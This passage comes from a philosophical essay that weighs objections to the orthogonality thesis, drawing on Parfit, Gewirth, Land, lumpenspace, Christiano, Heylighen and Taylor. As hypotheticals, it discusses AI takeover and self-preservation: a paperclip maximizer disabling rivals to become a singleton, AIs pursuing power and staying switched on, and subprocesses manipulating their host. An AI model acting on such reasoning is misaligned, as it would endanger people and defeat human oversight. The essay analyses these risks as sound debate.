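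The philosopher Peter Railton, whose hypothesis Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove the second ability without seriously damaging the first. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, highly intelligent systems would tend to become moral by default, though there could be exceptions. Dung replies that Railton's hypothesis is about moral abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. To undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton may come closer to this than Dung allows, since responding to what matters ethically could include caring about it. But deficits in psychopaths are evidence about human brains, and an AI may learn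 very differently.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer, and when Tuesday arrives he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

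Parfit thought this man was irrational. If he was right, final goals can be irrational, and wanting only paperclips might be another example. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says he need not be unintelligent. The man could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking what Bostrom calls sensitivity to "objective reason". Learning more facts wouldn't help him, because he isn't wrong about any. A rationalist can still say that a mind good at reasoning in general would be good at this kind of reasoning too. But Parfit's example doesn't support that claim, since the man seems to reason well about everything else.

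Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the man isn't so good at planning. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the example, in which the agent is called Hortense. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of this plan. Bostrom holds that intelligent agents normally have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change. Hortense's goals seem to change twice a week, so by Bostrom's own standard she is bad at means-ends reasoning.

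This is a good objection to calling Hortense intelligent, but it does not apply to the paperclip machine, whose goal stays the same from day to day and so never conflicts with its future goals. Street also described a being who is coherently indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays because, every Tuesday, he feels pain but doesn't mind it. Petersen agrees that this being is coherent, so the problem with Hortense's planning is her conflict with herself, not the strangeness of her preference.

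### Whether reflection gives a reason to change

Müller and Cannon charge that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their charge depends on what a capable mind would do when it thought about its own goals. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that could escape human control would have to think like the general.

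Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. A defender of orthogonality could say that the program can't reflect on its goals, can but doesn't, reflects but never revises them, or revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Since humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon think any of these answers needs a substantial argument.

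Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would do so. But he expects it to change the goal rarely or never, except in special situations. Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip unless it adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

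The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't judge its goal by some more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have the kind of stable final goal that rationalists say a superintelligence would abandon.

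Even so, the ability to reflect on a goal does not by itself give an agent a reason to change it. The reason has to come from something else, such as another goal, an inducement, or a moral fact that can motivate the agent independently of its existing desires. Humans have many goals, and a lawyer who quits to spend more time with her children probably wanted both a career and a family all along. Häggström adds that people often don't know what their final goals are, so they try out different ones, and he sees this flexibility as a sign of confusion, not of greater intelligence. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. That suggestion is less convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a cause.

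Müller and Cannon suspect that the defender of orthogonality relies on relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. Häggström calls this a straw man and says that he argues about ethics almost every day without being a moral realist. His argument about the standard for "better" doesn't need relativism. Even if preserving ecosystems really were a better goal than making paperclips, and the machine knew it, the machine would still need a motive to prefer the better goal.

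### Gewirth's argument from agency

The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that he could supply such a reason from the bare fact that someone is an agent. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies his argument to AI. The agent only has to act for purposes and be able to reason, and it doesn't need any moral beliefs to begin with. In the paperclip machine's case, Kornai's outline comes to roughly this:

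1. I voluntarily act for a purpose, which is to make paperclips.
2. This purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I could not act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
5. I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. Every other agent has a right to its freedom and well-being too.

The machine can accept the first four steps if "well-being" includes working hardware and a supply of electricity. Kornai notes that freedom and well-being resemble the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to have. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. If I have a right to electricity, other people have a duty not to cut it off. The machine can recognize that it will make fewer paperclips without electricity, but it doesn't have to conclude that anyone has a duty to leave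 the power on. It may protect its power supply without using the idea of duty.

Gewirth knew about this objection, and according to Kornai he took particular care to answer opponents who deny that there are any rights. But this step needs defending more than any other, because it introduces the argument's first moral claim. The next step is easier to defend, since a machine that claims a right just because it is an agent cannot consistently deny the same right to other agents.

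Kornai wants to turn Gewirth's reasoning into a formally verified proof. He points out that no AI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its utility function, and hopes to bind AIs to ethical principles in the same way. But a machine that tries to kill people, unlike one that tries to square the circle, may succeed, and the proof would show only that it had contradicted itself. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild", since we see agents living with contradictions all the time. He also worries that AIs might not recognize humans as agents, much as people who think goldfish have a three-second memory see no need to respect a goldfish's freedom.

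His later slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), still rely on Gewirth's principle. He distinguishes "players", who will admit that they can set their own goals, and argues that they submit to the principle by declaring themselves. It seems that a paperclip machine could easily avoid submitting by not declaring itself.

### Making a vague goal coherent

Petersen's own argument for ethical superintelligence starts from the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is, and doesn't assume that there are any moral facts. It is unclear, for example, whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy they would snap in use. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine has to work out some of its final goal for itself.

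This leads to a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a standard for choosing between versions of its goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, the choice is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. But people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better way, but "be happy" was too vague to guide him. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence among the agent's possible goals, its plans and its beliefs about the world. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to change. He thinks coherence is enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

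The argument then goes from coherence to ethics as follows:

1. A coherent plan has to fit with the goals of the agent's future selves, which will carry it out.
2. Software can be copied and modified, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future selves and its other successors.
3. The same thread of goals runs backwards, from the machine to the people who designed it. They wanted paperclips that someone could use, so the machine will want useful ones as well.
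4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's.
5. The machine therefore has to look for coherence among the goals of all creatures, which is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from successors to designers needs the most defence. An agent has a practical reason to care whether its successors share its goals, because they can make paperclips after it has gone, but it has no such reason to care what its designers intended. It can accept that their intentions help explain why it exists without adopting them, as people can accept that evolution shaped them for reproduction and still use contraception. Coherence also leaves too many possibilities open. A machine could remove the contradiction about tiny paperclips by deciding either that they count or that they don't. Petersen doesn't claim that coherence alone makes an agent ethical, and he mentions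 the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. He relies on the further belief that there are no sharp lines between agents, but Caligula could believe that too and conclude that it doesn't matter whose suffering he causes.

Petersen also allows an exception for simple goals. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he again writes that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard.

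### Morality might not favour humans

Even if the orthogonality thesis is false, and a capable mind would discover the moral truth and act on it, advanced AI could still be very dangerous to humans. *Against Coercion* points out that such an AI would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best design for that. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up almost all the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome. Kornai imagines AIs that decide, on moral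 grounds, to spare one "Noah" family and start again.

### What most people expect

Many people seem to assume that a smarter machine would have better motives. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), tested this in nine preregistered studies with a total of 3,895 British participants. In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, who began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. The instructions defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or the AI was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

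Participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale before and after the breakthrough. Their ratings of moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for the AI. Inferring greater moral competence from the breakthrough is reasonable, and Dung would accept it. But ratings of moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for the AI. Trust in the AI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

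These results concern what people believe about intelligence and morality, not whether those beliefs are true. Participants may have been thinking of commercial chatbots, which are trained to be helpful. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgments, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. In the last study, the researchers asked 365 people directly how a jump in intelligence would change an AI. Participants expected the AI to become more motivated to act morally and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

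## The view that competition favours some goals over others

Even if the paperclip machine never finds a reason to change its goal, rivals with other goals might outcompete it until it disappears. If agents that want intelligence, options or power for their own sake survive more often or make more copies of themselves, their goals will become common and others will become rare. People who hold this view can accept that an agent with almost any goal is possible, but they deny that agents with arbitrary goals would last.

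Anthony Berglas gives a simple version of this argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. Several superintelligent machines are making paperclips when one of them loses that goal through a programming error. From then on, it does only what helps it continue to exist. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it displaces the others over time. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once a puff of wind knocks it over, it won't stand up again by itself.

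Berglas also claims that the only real goal of anything, including an apple tree's genes, is to exist. This confuses why a thing still exists with what it is trying to do. People kept running the chess program Deep Blue because it played well, but it chose its moves to win the game, not to stay switched on. The story about the paperclip machines depends only on the premise that making paperclips slows a machine down, so it doesn't require this claim.

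### Nick Land and diagonality

Nick Land argued against orthogonality on his blog Xenosystems, which is now defunct, though part of it has been published as a book. In *Book review*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2024) reports that Land's followers generally recommend starting with the book.

Land begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to pursue the same few means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called these "basic AI drives", and they include self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. For example, a machine has to stay switched on to achieve its goal, whether that is making paperclips or curing cancer. Defenders of orthogonality also accept instrumental convergence, and Bostrom argued for both in his 2012 paper.

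Land draws a much stronger conclusion. In a post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, nature has only ever produced final goals by inflating instrumental ones. Sex, for example, helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people now want it for its own sake. Land thinks the drive to become more intelligent will eventually win out, because a mind that keeps improving itself will outcompete one that doesn't.

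This view is a form of diagonality. If final goals converge as minds become more intelligent, the agents on Bostrom's graph lie closer and closer to a single line, and you can infer more about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. In Land's version, they converge on the goal of increasing intelligence itself. He doesn't expect them to converge on morality, or the result to be good for humans. Diagonality contradicts even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis if it is about all possible agents, but not if it is only about the agents that survive competition.

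Land's account of where final goals come from, even if right, doesn't show that they converge. Humans turned means into ends and came to want music, chess and other things that do little for survival. Pollack finds Land's history plausible but draws the opposite lesson, that if nature has no purpose of its own, people are free to choose any goals they like, including human ones.

In the essay "Will-to-Think", Land asks whether anyone could reasonably refuse to become more intelligent. Defenders of orthogonality often say that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He argues that refusing the pill is self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to trust something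 more than he trusts intelligence, but he needs his intelligence to decide what to trust.

Turning down such a pill doesn't seem self-defeating. Gandhi can trust his reasoning completely and conclude from it that the pill has, say, a one in ten chance of turning him into a murderer. As one of Land's critics has pointed out, Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent. But Land can still reply that if Gandhi refuses the pill and a less scrupulous rival takes it, the rival may end up in charge.

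### Five jobs for a paperclip maximizer

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies this reasoning to AI. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as lumpenspace, also edited an online collection of Land's writings on orthogonality. Lumpenspace rejects the idea that we should expect a reflective, self-improving AI to stay attached to a simple goal it picked up in training. But lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, and that no argument would persuade every mind. Lumpenspace also agrees that powerful systems that don't reflect on their goals could do enormous damage, and thinks they probably account for most of the near-term danger.

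Among agents that have to compete and improve themselves in complicated environments, lumpenspace expects an advantage for goals that lead directly through greater intelligence, more options and a better world model. A paperclip maximizer has to do five things to keep up:

1. Learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to win.
2. Keep the concept of a paperclip usable while its picture of the world changes.
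3. Go on treating paperclips as its final goal after finding out that the goal was an accident of training.
4. Refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.
5. Hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly.

The first and last of these aren't extra burdens, since a machine that wants intelligence for its own sake also has to learn physics and hold off rivals. The third is a burden only if the discovery leads the machine to give up its goal, and lumpenspace doesn't explain why it would. As one commenter replied, people know that their values are by-products of evolution and still care about them. The remaining two, translating "paperclip" into new concepts and turning down useful changes, could be real burdens, but a machine that wants intelligence may face them too. "Intelligence" is hardly easier to define than "paperclip", and there are many ways to get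 more of it.

Lumpenspace finds some support in human history. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't guess that its builders descended from animals concerned with food and mates. An urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the cosmic microwave background, and a desire for status led to category theory and to people ruining their lives over chess. These examples suggest that goals can broaden as minds become more capable. But human goals broadened in many directions at once, and ruining one's life over chess brings no evolutionary advantage.

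### A single dominant agent

A machine with a stupid goal might escape competition by getting far enough ahead to disable every rival. It would then be what AI theorists call a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, with no competitors left to replace it. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux, and answers that a singleton would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which takes intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire dominated the worlds they knew but were still subject to selection. Berglas similarly expects that some part of a lone AI would start improving itself and come to dominate the rest.

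A singleton has to be intelligent to watch for threats, but it does not follow that it has to want intelligence for its own sake. Threats from within are more serious. Empires fell apart partly because governors and generals had ambitions of their own. An AI made of identical copies might avoid this, since software can compare its copies and correct errors, but one that splits into many specialized parts might not.

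Lumpenspace also lists observations that would count against the essay. Increasingly capable models might preserve their literal training targets perfectly through major changes in their concepts. Self-modifying systems might protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general desire for more options. Agents that optimize for intelligence might routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments. Reflection might leave narrow goals intact, in people or in AI. Finally, a singleton might lock in a simple goal before competition had any effect, though lumpenspace thinks this would only make the view less comforting. A contest between intelligence-optimizing agents and agents with narrow goals would be the best test, because it directly tests the claim about competition. Perfect preservation is too strict a test, since a model could preserve its goal imperfectly but well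 enough to act on it.

### Whether anyone holds the view under attack

Some commenters thought that lumpenspace was arguing against a view that nobody held. One asked who had ever said to expect a reflective AI to stay bound to a simple goal from its training, when writers on AI risk have long discussed how goals might change along with concepts. The same commenter argued that even the strong form of the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch in a universe with no competitors, and took it as obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others.

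Another commenter replied that people often do bring up the orthogonality thesis when someone suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal. Lumpenspace cited one of the informal polls in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. The poll is some evidence that people read the thesis too broadly, but it didn't cover whether a simple goal would survive self-improvement.

The first commenter is right that the strong form makes no prediction about competition, but the extra work that lumpenspace describes is still relevant to it. If keeping a goal while concepts change takes extra work, a paperclip maximizer alone in the universe would have to do that work too, and Arbital counts any such difficulty against the thesis. So lumpenspace's argument, if it succeeded, would refute the strong form without appealing to natural selection.

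Other readers doubted that competition favours intelligence. One wrote that ants are enormously successful, and that small software agents that needed few resources to copy themselves and picked up useful tricks from one another might beat much smarter agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another reader pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection works against any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. The eventual winners might be like locusts, just clever enough to spread through space and eat what they find. Intelligence has benefited humans greatly, but nobody knows whether increasing it would still help at much higher levels. If it wouldn't, Land's own reasoning implies that the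 locust-like agents would win.

### What wanting power for its own sake adds

Even if competition favours agents that gather power, it doesn't follow that they have to want power as an end. Suppose two machines each start with one unit of resources, and whatever they reinvest doubles every year. The first wants only power, so it reinvests everything and has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units after ten years. The second wants paperclips and spends a tenth of its resources on them at the start of each year. Its resources grow by a factor of only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 a year, so it has about 357 units after ten years and loses, as the machines in Berglas's story do.

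But the second machine is also bad at making paperclips. If each unit of resources makes a ton of paperclips, the machine makes about 45 tons over the ten years and can make 357 more at the end, or about 402 in all. A third machine that wants paperclips could reinvest everything for ten years, grow as fast as the power-seeker, and then make 1,024 tons. Selection depends on what agents do, and the first and third machines do the same things for those ten years. Instrumental convergence is therefore an awkward starting point for Land, because competition is less able to favour one goal over another when every goal reliably leads to the same behaviour.

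A commenter on Berglas's essay observed that a paperclip maximizer will lose to more patient rivals if it strongly prefers paperclips today to paperclips tomorrow, but that power-seekers can be impatient too. A patient paperclip maximizer will tend to beat a power-seeker that values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as highly as a 50% chance tomorrow, so patience matters more than the goal in this example.

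Patience doesn't help if the competition never ends. A machine that always has another rival to beat must either make paperclips and fall behind, or put off its goal forever and act just like a machine that wants only power. This is probably the strongest argument for Land's view, but it assumes that the rivals are so evenly matched that diverting even a few resources to paperclips is fatal.

An agent that wants power for its own sake might also save some effort. Arbital argues that fetching milk because you want to drink it isn't vastly harder than fetching milk because you just want to fetch it. That seems right, but a paperclip maximizer still has to store its goal and check that its plans serve it. An agent with a different goal might also get better bargains from its rivals.

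### How much a small handicap matters

In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano suggested several ways an agent's goal might make it less efficient. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. Suppressing them would take constant effort, and an agent that only wanted to expand its influence might save some of this effort by letting its own character change. Some useful algorithms may also be built around optimizing sensory input, so redirecting them to anything else could take a fixed fraction of the agent's resources. And if an agent's goal has to shape even its small-scale behaviour, agents with more complex goals will have slightly more work to do.

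These disadvantages might affect other agents more than the paperclip maximizer. Christiano said that when he imagines orthogonality failing, human values seem much more likely to lose out than paperclip maximizing. He therefore thinks that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news.

To estimate how much a small loss of efficiency would matter, Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Productivity varies randomly and follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, which means that about two-thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical productivity. If one project's typical productivity is a fraction r of the other's, its chance of winning is

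P = Φ(log₂ r / √2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 is there because both projects vary. With a 5% handicap, r is 0.95 and log₂ r is about −0.074. Dividing by √2 gives −0.052, and the chance of winning is about 48%. With a 50% handicap, log₂ r is −1, dividing by √2 gives −0.707, and the chance falls to about 24%. Christiano called the 5% loss regrettable but "far from catastrophic".

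He also noted that the disadvantage grows over time if luck averages out. If each project gets a new random productivity in every round and its resources multiply accordingly, the effect of the handicap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n, while the effect of luck grows only with √n. The chance of being ahead after n rounds is then Φ(√n × log₂ r / √2).

| Typical productivity compared with rival | 1 round | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
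| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| 95% | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 24% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A 5% handicap hardly matters in one round of competition but is close to ruinous over 1,000. The argument from competition therefore applies only if the contest is long, and it may not be. A commenter on Berglas's essay made a similar point about natural selection. We could assume that an AI that had already travelled across the universe had been through some sort of evolution, but an AI we had just built could have almost any goal. However, an AI that sent out many slightly different copies of itself could evolve much faster than any animal.

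### Whether evolved values tell us about AI

In the August 2026 paper on the origin of values, Heylighen doubts that a machine with one fixed goal could be intelligent enough to compete. In living things, intelligence and values evolved together. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so natural selection equipped it with mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can be fatal. Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called these vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste is unpleasant and also predicts illness. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. Because the organism relies on many such mechanisms, no single part of it contains its utility function.

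Heylighen thinks that any real-world intelligence needs values to tell it what to ignore. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to examine 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider everything. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and life offers far more possibilities than chess.

Given these numbers, no agent can consider everything, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs human or biological values to decide what to consider. Chess programs estimate how likely a position is to lead to a win, and they beat the best human players. A paperclip machine could similarly learn that the price of steel matters and the colour of the factory door usually doesn't. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts tend to work only in particular domains, and that a mind with many competing values adapts better than one obsessed with a single goal.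 That may be true of many designs, but a paperclip machine could also pay attention to many different things if it learned that doing so led to more paperclips.

Heylighen thinks the lesson from evolution only partly applies to designed systems, because natural selection favoured animals that survived, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI to be submissive, even sycophantic, with no drive to survive or dominate. Because language models absorb human values in training, he thinks a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

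Land and Heylighen both start from evolution, but they make opposite predictions about AI because they disagree about what will select AI systems. Heylighen is right that these systems currently depend on people who find them useful, but an AI can be useful to someone because it is good at acquiring resources. A firm that uses AI agents to trade shares will keep the ones that make the most money. Berglas points out that software projects already compete for funding, and that usefulness is only one reason some get more than others. Selection by users could therefore produce AI that is very good at gaining power for its owners, and would keep that AI obedient only as long as the owners could replace it.

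## The view that goals and beliefs cannot be fully separated

Bostrom and Land disagree about where goals end up as minds become more intelligent, but both assume that a mind's goal can be considered apart from its intelligence. Jessica Taylor doubts that the two separate so neatly. They would if each mind had a value-like part that stayed the same however much it thought, and a belief-like part that ended up the same in every sufficiently intelligent mind. Taylor's obliqueness thesis says that many parts of a mind fit neither description, because they change as the mind becomes more intelligent but don't converge. The thesis therefore implies that strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false.

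Taylor argues against diagonality on the grounds that two ideally rational agents could disagree forever. The expected utility formula allows any utility function, and conditionalization allows any starting probabilities for claims that no evidence could test. Taylor adds that anyone who says all final goals converge has to justify such a strong claim.

How much values change with intelligence remains an open question. Taylor guesses that the two are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but admits it's unclear what question this answers. A commenter guessed 60 degrees. Lumpenspace, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, but also claims that values change towards a desire for more intelligence. Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, because we can choose a course, but it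 has to allow for some change in our values.

Taylor makes several arguments against strong orthogonality. One is that the same choices are consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. Another is that an idealized mathematical reasoner revises its opinions even on questions that no proof can settle. A third is that an agent's goals may not survive when it learns new concepts. Taylor's other arguments concern the length of an agent's description, the limits on its computing power, and what happens when it reflects.

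### The length of an agent's description

Arbital's wording of strong orthogonality also rules out any extra "complication" beyond the goal's "computational tractability" (how hard it is to compute what would achieve it). Taylor suggests that we could measure complication by the length of the agent's code. The strong form then implies that

K(agent) ≈ K(intelligence) + K(goal) + c.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program, as in AIXI, and c is a fixed allowance for connecting the two parts.

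The sum is too high if the goal can reuse something the intelligence already contains. In this invented example, a planner and its world model take up 1,000,000 bits, and each of two goals would take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch. The world model already contains most of the concepts in goal A but none of those in goal B. The table leaves out c.

| | Goal described from scratch | Bits already in the world model | Bits the goal adds | Whole agent |
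| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal A | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000,100 |
| Goal B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The formula predicts 1,001,000 bits for both agents. The error is less than a tenth of one percent, but it greatly changes estimates of the agents' relative probability based on description length. If each extra bit halves an agent's probability, as it halves the weight of AIXI's hypotheses, the agent with goal A is 2⁹⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁷¹, times as likely as the other. Taylor gives the example of a mind that understands the world by building abstract algebraic structures and looking for analogies to them. Goals expressed in terms of those structures would take unusually few bits to specify in such a mind.

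This is a good argument against treating all goals of the same length as equally likely. It is weaker against the strong form as Arbital words it, because sharing concepts makes some agents shorter than the formula predicts but none longer. If some design can accept either goal, goal B still adds only its own 1,000 bits and no *extra* complication.

The discount also may not favour the goals that critics of the paperclip machine have in mind. A machine that understands offices has a concept of paperclips, just as it has concepts of happiness and knowledge, and could refer to any of them in few bits. A difference of ten bits would still change the probability by a factor of 1,024, but nobody has shown which of these goals has the shortest description. The huge ratio in the example is also not a forecast, because developers don't pick AI systems at random.

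### Limited agents and consistent preferences

Taylor objects to using the free choice of utility function in decision theory as evidence for orthogonality, because this assumes an extremely intelligent agent from the start. If the world can vary in 30 yes-or-no ways, the agent must sum over about a billion possible worlds for each action. With 300 ways, it must sum over about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real systems have to take shortcuts, such as sampling possibilities or learning by trial and error, and there is no reason to expect the resulting preferences to fit a utility function exactly.

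More intelligent agents are under pressure to make their preferences consistent. Suppose a machine prefers staples to pins, pins to paperclips, and paperclips to staples, and will pay a dollar to swap anything for something it prefers. A trader can swap its paperclips for pins, then the pins for staples, then the staples for paperclips. The machine now has its original paperclips and three dollars less, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. A machine intelligent enough to notice this would presumably change its preferences.

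Taylor concludes that intelligence and preferences are correlated. It is awkward to combine low intelligence with perfectly consistent preferences, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. This correlation would make strong orthogonality false. Taylor thinks it also casts doubt on the weak form, because very inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be.

But the pressure is only towards consistent preferences. The machine can escape the trader by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its choice determines whether it likes staples, pins or paperclips best. Becoming more intelligent gives it a reason to settle on an order, but not to put paperclips last. The argument therefore refutes only a version of orthogonality that includes incoherent goals, which most defenders already exclude, and does not rule out a paperclip maximizer. It also depends on the claim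 that highly optimized agents end up maximizing expected utility, which Tarsney doubts.

The formula doesn't prove orthogonality either. One of Taylor's commenters observed that a rational agent's choices might have to fit *some* utility function and also meet other requirements that the theory leaves out.

### Symmetries that an agent notices on reflection

Taylor argues that people who think more about their values tend to notice that they treat similar things differently, and then make their values more uniform. One of Taylor's examples is that people are far too cautious about bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor they were. If they maximize expected utility and each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $1 billion.

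The refusal implies that the next $110 is worth no more to them than the last $100, so the value of a dollar falls by a factor of at least 1.1 every time their wealth rises by $210. These shrinking values have a finite sum, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 2,310 times what a dollar is worth to them now. The value of a dollar rises as their wealth falls, so losing $1,680 is at least 2,400 times as bad for them as losing a dollar. Someone who sees this may well decide to start taking the small bet.

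Taylor finds it hard to describe such changes as learning new facts while keeping the same values. The bettor's change seems easier to describe that way. Most people want money for what it buys, so the bettor may just have learned that refusing small bets is a bad way to get money. Some of Taylor's other examples are also partly about facts, such as whether a person has to keep the same atoms to remain the same person.

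The Repugnant Conclusion is a better example, because it concerns what is good in itself. It is the claim that a large population of very happy people would be worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Some people who reject this claim find that they accept premises that seem to imply it, so they have to give something up. But philosophers who have studied the problem for decades still disagree about what to give up. Taylor says that people who have thought more about such arguments are more likely to accept them, but he offers no measurements, and those people may also have read the same books.

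If reflection does have this effect, it is a problem for the strong form, because an agent whose goal treats similar things differently would have to avoid noticing or caring about the difference to keep that goal. The paperclip machine seems less vulnerable than people are, since its goal already treats every paperclip alike. Noticing an asymmetry also doesn't always give an agent a reason to remove it, as with Parfit's man, who knows that he treats Tuesdays differently.

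### Subprocesses that take over

An AI designed with separate parts for beliefs and goals may end up controlled by something else. Taylor argues this from thought experiments in which a system searches through a huge number of programs and one of them is an agent with its own aims. AI theorists have called such agents "optimization daemons".

AIXI's way of learning could let a simulated creature manipulate the agent. For illustration, suppose that an accurate program for predicting the world is 500 bits long, and that a 490-bit program simulates a creature that wants to influence our world. The creature works out what the accurate program would predict and makes the same predictions, so no observation rules it out. Because its program is ten bits shorter, AIXI gives it 1,024 times the weight. The creature later makes a false prediction that building a certain machine will produce a vast number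 of paperclips. AIXI, whose goal in this example is to make paperclips, builds the machine, which serves the creature's purposes.

Taylor concludes only that a realistic way to divide an agent into beliefs and goals, if there is one, will probably look very different from the obvious one. One commenter was confident that an agent could be designed with an immune system against daemons. The commenter argued that weak orthogonality still holds despite Taylor's arguments, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could in principle arrive at any coherent utility function whose terms closely match reality.

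The daemon shows that a goal written into a design may not be the one that controls the finished system, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to build a paperclip maximizer or a friendly AI. It doesn't show that goals and intelligence are inseparable, since the daemon has its own goal and pursues it intelligently. The problem counts against strong orthogonality only if some goals take more effort to protect than others, as Christiano suggested when he described the effort of suppressing internal processes that spread themselves.

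### The untidiness of human brains

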